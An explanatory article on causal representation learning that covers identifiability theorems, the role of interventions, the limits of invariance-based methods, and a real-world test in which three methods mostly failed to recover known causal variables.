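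## Can a network be trained so that its internal variables match the causes in the world?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's diagnosis, the arrow ran from the reported symptoms to the disease, which is the reverse of the causal direction. **Causal representation learning** aims to train networks whose internal variables stand for causes in the world, with arrows between them that point from cause to effect. This is possible in theory, given data from enough suitable experiments, but when researchers tried three methods on a simple physical system, all three mostly failed.

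In the 2021 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues call this a central problem for AI, because most research on causality assumes that someone has already chosen the variables. A hospital's records have a column for fever, but a photograph has only pixels. They suppose that a few causal variables generate each image:

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

Schölkopf and colleagues propose a network with three parts. An encoder estimates the causal variables from an image, a structural causal model describes how they affect each other, and a decoder turns them back into an image. The encoder has to infer causes from effects, because an image is an effect of whatever it shows. The other two parts run in the causal direction. The researchers concede that recovering the full causal model may often be an unreasonable goal.

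A network cannot recover the true variables exactly, because images don't determine whether it should store temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual standard, in which each learned variable must be an invertible function of exactly one true variable. If the data guarantee this, the variables are identifiable. A weaker standard requires a method to recover only blocks of variables, but a block that mixes disease with fever can't be used to find out which causes the other.

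### Many sets of variables produce the same images

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that unlabelled images can't identify even independent variables without further assumptions. Suppose each image shows a disc, whose position A and brightness B are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

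- P = (A + B)/√2
- Q = (A − B)/√2

P and Q are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder can recover A as (P + Q)/√2 and B as (P − Q)/√2, then draw the disc. So a network that stores P and Q can generate the same images, with the same probabilities, as one that stores A and B. But moving the disc changes both P and Q, so neither stands for position. Converting A and B to P and Q is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a reflection, and any other rotation would also leave the distribution unchanged.

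The problem extends beyond normal distributions, because one can stretch the scale of each variable to make it normal, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. The theorem covers any independent variables with a probability density, including evenly spread ones.

Real images might still have some structure that helps, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to give each factor, such as position or brightness, its own variable. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

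Causal relations between the variables create a further ambiguity. Suppose a camera photographs a heater and a thermometer. The heater setting C has variance 1, and the thermometer reading is

E = 4C + N

where N is independent noise with variance 1. As von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, a network could store the noise terms instead of the causal variables. Here it would store C and N, and its decoder would compute E before drawing the thermometer. C and N are independent, so this description has no arrows at all. The causal link between the heater and the thermometer has disappeared into the decoder.

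### Correlated factors

Many methods look for independent variables, but the factors in real images are often correlated. For example, tall people tend to have long feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model with independent variables can't both match such data perfectly and store height and foot length separately. If height H and foot length F are jointly normally distributed and rescaled to the same variance, then H + F and H − F are independent. Such a model could therefore match the data by storing H + F, which measures a person's overall size, and H − F, which measures their height relative to their foot length.

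Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, mostly on images in which they had correlated two factors. In one set of computer-drawn scenes, they correlated object size with viewing angle and scored how hard the two were to separate in the model's variables. The score rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.38 with the strongest, while the median for other pairs of factors stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller on two other sets, where the scores rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

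A little extra information solved much of the problem. Correcting the finished models with 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often separated the factors perfectly.

Träuble and colleagues examined one model trained with the strongest correlation. It had mixed size and angle but separated the other factors well, and it could still reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. This is evidence that a network can handle inputs that break a correlation from training without storing the two factors separately. However, they chose the model for its high overall separation score, and reconstructing an image is an easier test than predicting something from it.

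### What interventions add

Interventions can show which description of the heater and thermometer is right. Suppose experimenters disconnect the thermometer and set its reading at random. In the description with C and E, only E has changed. In the description with C and N, the noise must now equal E − 4C, so it now depends on the heater.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that experiments like this can identify both the causal variables and the arrows between them, whatever the form of the causal mechanisms. For any number of variables, their theorem requires:

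- two data sets for each variable, in which interventions give it two clearly different distributions and cut it off from its usual causes
- knowledge of which data sets form a pair, though not of which variable changed in them
- a process that turns the variables into images without noise, is the same in every data set, and never gives two different states the same image
- the correct number of variables
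- no causal effects that exactly cancel out.

The proof compares how often the same image occurs in two data sets. Suppose experimenters draw the heater setting from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is 0 in one data set and 1 in the other. Everything else works as before, so any difference in how often a photograph occurs must come from the heater. For a photograph taken at setting c,

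log(frequency in the second set / frequency in the first set) = c − ½

The ratio therefore reveals the heater setting in each photograph, even to someone who doesn't know what a heater looks like. A network can estimate the ratio by learning to guess which data set a photograph came from. Two more data sets, in which experimenters set the thermometer, reveal E in the same way.

The causal direction is then easy to find. The two variables are associated when experimenters set the heater but independent when they set the thermometer, so the heater must affect the thermometer.

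The interventions have to cut a variable off from its causes. If the experimenters had only made the thermometer noisier, C and N would still be independent, and the description without arrows would still fit.

With only two causal variables, ordinary data and one intervention on each variable are enough to recover them, unless the mechanisms happen to be finely tuned to each other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on 50 artificial systems in which each "image" consisted of just two numbers. They fitted models with different assumptions about the causal arrow between the variables and about which variable each intervention had changed. In most cases the correct model fitted new data best, and only the correct model reliably recovered the variables.

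Other results relax some assumptions but strengthen others. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) requires at most one intervention per hidden variable and doesn't require knowing how many variables there are. Its result concerns the causal graph, and *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) treats recovering the graph as a separate goal from recovering the variables themselves. A method by Simon Buchholz and colleagues recovers both the graph and the variables from one intervention per variable, if the causal relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

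A third approach uses sequences of images. CITRIS, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, assumes that variables affect each other only from one time step to the next. The order of the frames therefore determines the direction of every causal link, much as the order of layers does inside a network. CITRIS also needs a record of which variable the experimenters intervened on at each step.

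| Method or result | Data it needs | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number of variables | Two interventions on each variable, in known pairs | Variables and arrows |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Ordinary data and one intervention on each variable | Variables and arrows |
| Jiang and Aragam | At most one intervention on each variable | Arrows |
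| Buchholz and colleagues | Ordinary data and one intervention on each variable | Variables and arrows, if the causal relations are linear |
| CITRIS | Sequences with a record of the interventions | Variables, with the direction of the arrows fixed by time |

A laboratory could plausibly collect data of this kind by treating cells with many chemicals, without knowing what each one acts on. Photographs from the internet don't come with a matching pair of interventions for everything they show.

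### Why stable predictions are not enough

Researchers who can't intervene on each variable might hope to identify causes from a weaker signal, such as how well predictions hold across environments. A target's direct causes predict it equally well whatever happens to the other variables, so a network that predicts the target well in every environment may have found those causes. Invariant risk minimisation is based on this idea.

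Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* that this is false. Suppose two hidden variables generate an image and also affect a target:

Y = 2Z₁ + Z₂ + noise

One network's encoder recovers Z₁ and Z₂, and its last layer computes 2Z₁ + Z₂. Another stores W₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and W₂ = Z₁, and its last layer computes W₁ + W₂. Both make the same prediction for every image, so no change in the data, however extreme, can distinguish them.

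In general, let g⁻¹ be the correct encoder, f the correct rule for predicting Y from the hidden variables, and Ψ any invertible function. Then

f ∘ g⁻¹ = (f ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ g⁻¹)

where ∘ means applying the function on the right first. The expression on the right describes a network whose encoder scrambles the variables and whose last layer unscrambles them. Bing and colleagues show that if interventions can set the hidden variables to any values, only one overall predictor minimises the worst-case error. But infinitely many encoders are compatible with it.

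Requiring the last layer to be linear doesn't solve the problem, because one target constrains only one direction in the space of hidden variables. If Y depends only on Z₁, an encoder could store Z₁ correctly but replace Z₂ with Z₂ + Z₁³, and the last layer would give zero weight to the second variable.

Bing and colleagues note that none of this matters to someone who only wants good predictions after a shift, because the overall predictor is the same. Their result is also compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem that a causal model can be recovered from an agent's choices, because the observer in that theorem already knows the variables, while the encoder here has to discover them.

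### A test on a real system

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data that satisfy the methods' own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, several sensors and a camera. The hidden variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A computer controlled all five, so the researchers knew their true values and could impose causal relations between them.

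They tested Buchholz's method, CITRIS, and a method that compares several kinds of measurement. They also repeated each test on simulated data, in which the same five settings produced noiseless images and sensor readings.

| Method | Measure | Real data | Simulated data | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | Correlation of learned with true variables | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
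| Buchholz and colleagues | Errors in the arrows | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS | Match between each learned variable and its true variable | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS | Largest match with a wrong variable | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

Buchholz's method worked fairly well on the simulated data. On the real data, it averaged 7.6 errors in the arrows between five variables, which form only ten pairs, and its graphs varied greatly from run to run. Gamella and colleagues blame noise from the flickering light and the sensors, which violates the method's assumption that the same settings always produce the same image.

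CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so noise can't be the main reason. The researchers left out a step that the original work used to help choose between trained models, because it requires the true values of the variables. That was reasonable, since nobody would have those values in a real application, but it may have contributed to the failure.

The remaining method looks for the variables that two sets of measurements share. It recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover either filter angle from the camera and an angle sensor, even though each sensor's reading was almost a copy of the true angle. A network of the same design learned to predict the angles from the images when trained with labels, so the images did contain that information.

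The comparison mainly tests whether the methods can recover variables from real images. It can't show whether they would find real causal relations, because a computer program created the relations between the settings. The researchers warn that success in the tunnel wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere. Failure is more informative, since the tunnel is much simpler than most places where people would want to use these methods.

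Scores like these can mislead even when they are high. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every metric it examines for the recovery of hidden variables fails in at least one common setting. If two true variables have a correlation of 0.9, for example, a network that stores the first one twice and never stores the second gets an average correlation of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 with the true variables.

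Gamella and colleagues measured how well the methods recovered the variables, not whether those variables helped with a later task. Locatello and colleagues found no evidence in their 12,000 models that better-separated variables reduced the number of labelled examples needed for new tasks. This result and Träuble's model that handled unseen combinations give little reason to think that separating the factors is what makes a network robust. But none of those models had learned causal relations between its variables, so the benefit of a full causal representation under a shift remains largely untested.

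### Recovering concepts without the arrows

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, propose a more modest goal for large models trained on broad data. Instead of recovering everything that generates an image or a text, they try to recover only the concepts someone cares about. They define a simple concept as a direction a in the space of hidden variables Z, so that all images with the same amount b of the concept satisfy

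⟨a, Z⟩ = b

For example, a could be redness and b its intensity. The data consist of an ordinary collection of images and several filtered collections, such as one of photographs of dark red objects. The filtering can be imprecise, as when people judge the colours by eye.

Comparing frequencies works here too. Suppose people's errors in judging redness are normally distributed with variance 1, and they collect objects of apparent redness 2 in one set and objects of apparent redness 1 in another. If an object's true redness is t, the log of the ratio of its frequency in the first set to its frequency in the second is t plus a constant. The ratio therefore depends only on redness, whatever else is in the picture.

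Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 data sets are enough to recover n simple concepts, up to their order, scale and starting point. Most earlier guarantees require about as many data sets as there are hidden variables, and there could be thousands of those. The new result also doesn't require interventions.

The method doesn't recover causal direction, because selecting patients with a fever also selects more patients with the disease, whichever causes the other.

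The researchers suggest that large models do learn representations of this kind, which would partly explain why they perform so well. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes suitably filtered data, and a language model's training text may not provide such data. Their experiment with LLaMA, Meta's language model, assumes that the model already represents truth as a direction. They used that assumption to design a new way of steering the model towards true answers, which improved its performance on a test of truthfulness. This is evidence that the direction is useful, but the experiment didn't test how the model learned it.

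Researchers must also match the learned variables to human concepts. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) presents a way to do this with few labels, once another method has recovered the variables. One version was slightly less accurate than a neural network at the same task, but used one hundredth of the computing time.

### Building the arrows in

If people already know the causal relations between the concepts, they can give the model the causal graph. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) does this. It also assumes that the experimenters know which variables each intervention changed and that the observations are linear combinations of the hidden variables. The model then only has to recover the variables. Most of the theory of causal representation learning doesn't assume that the graph or the intervention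 targets are known.

Building a causal graph into a network can make its computation run in the same direction as causation in the world. But the designer supplied that direction, so the match isn't evidence that the network learned anything about causation.

A designer could also build in the wrong causal direction without noticing, because a flexible model in which fever causes disease can fit a single clinic's records as well as one in which disease causes fever.
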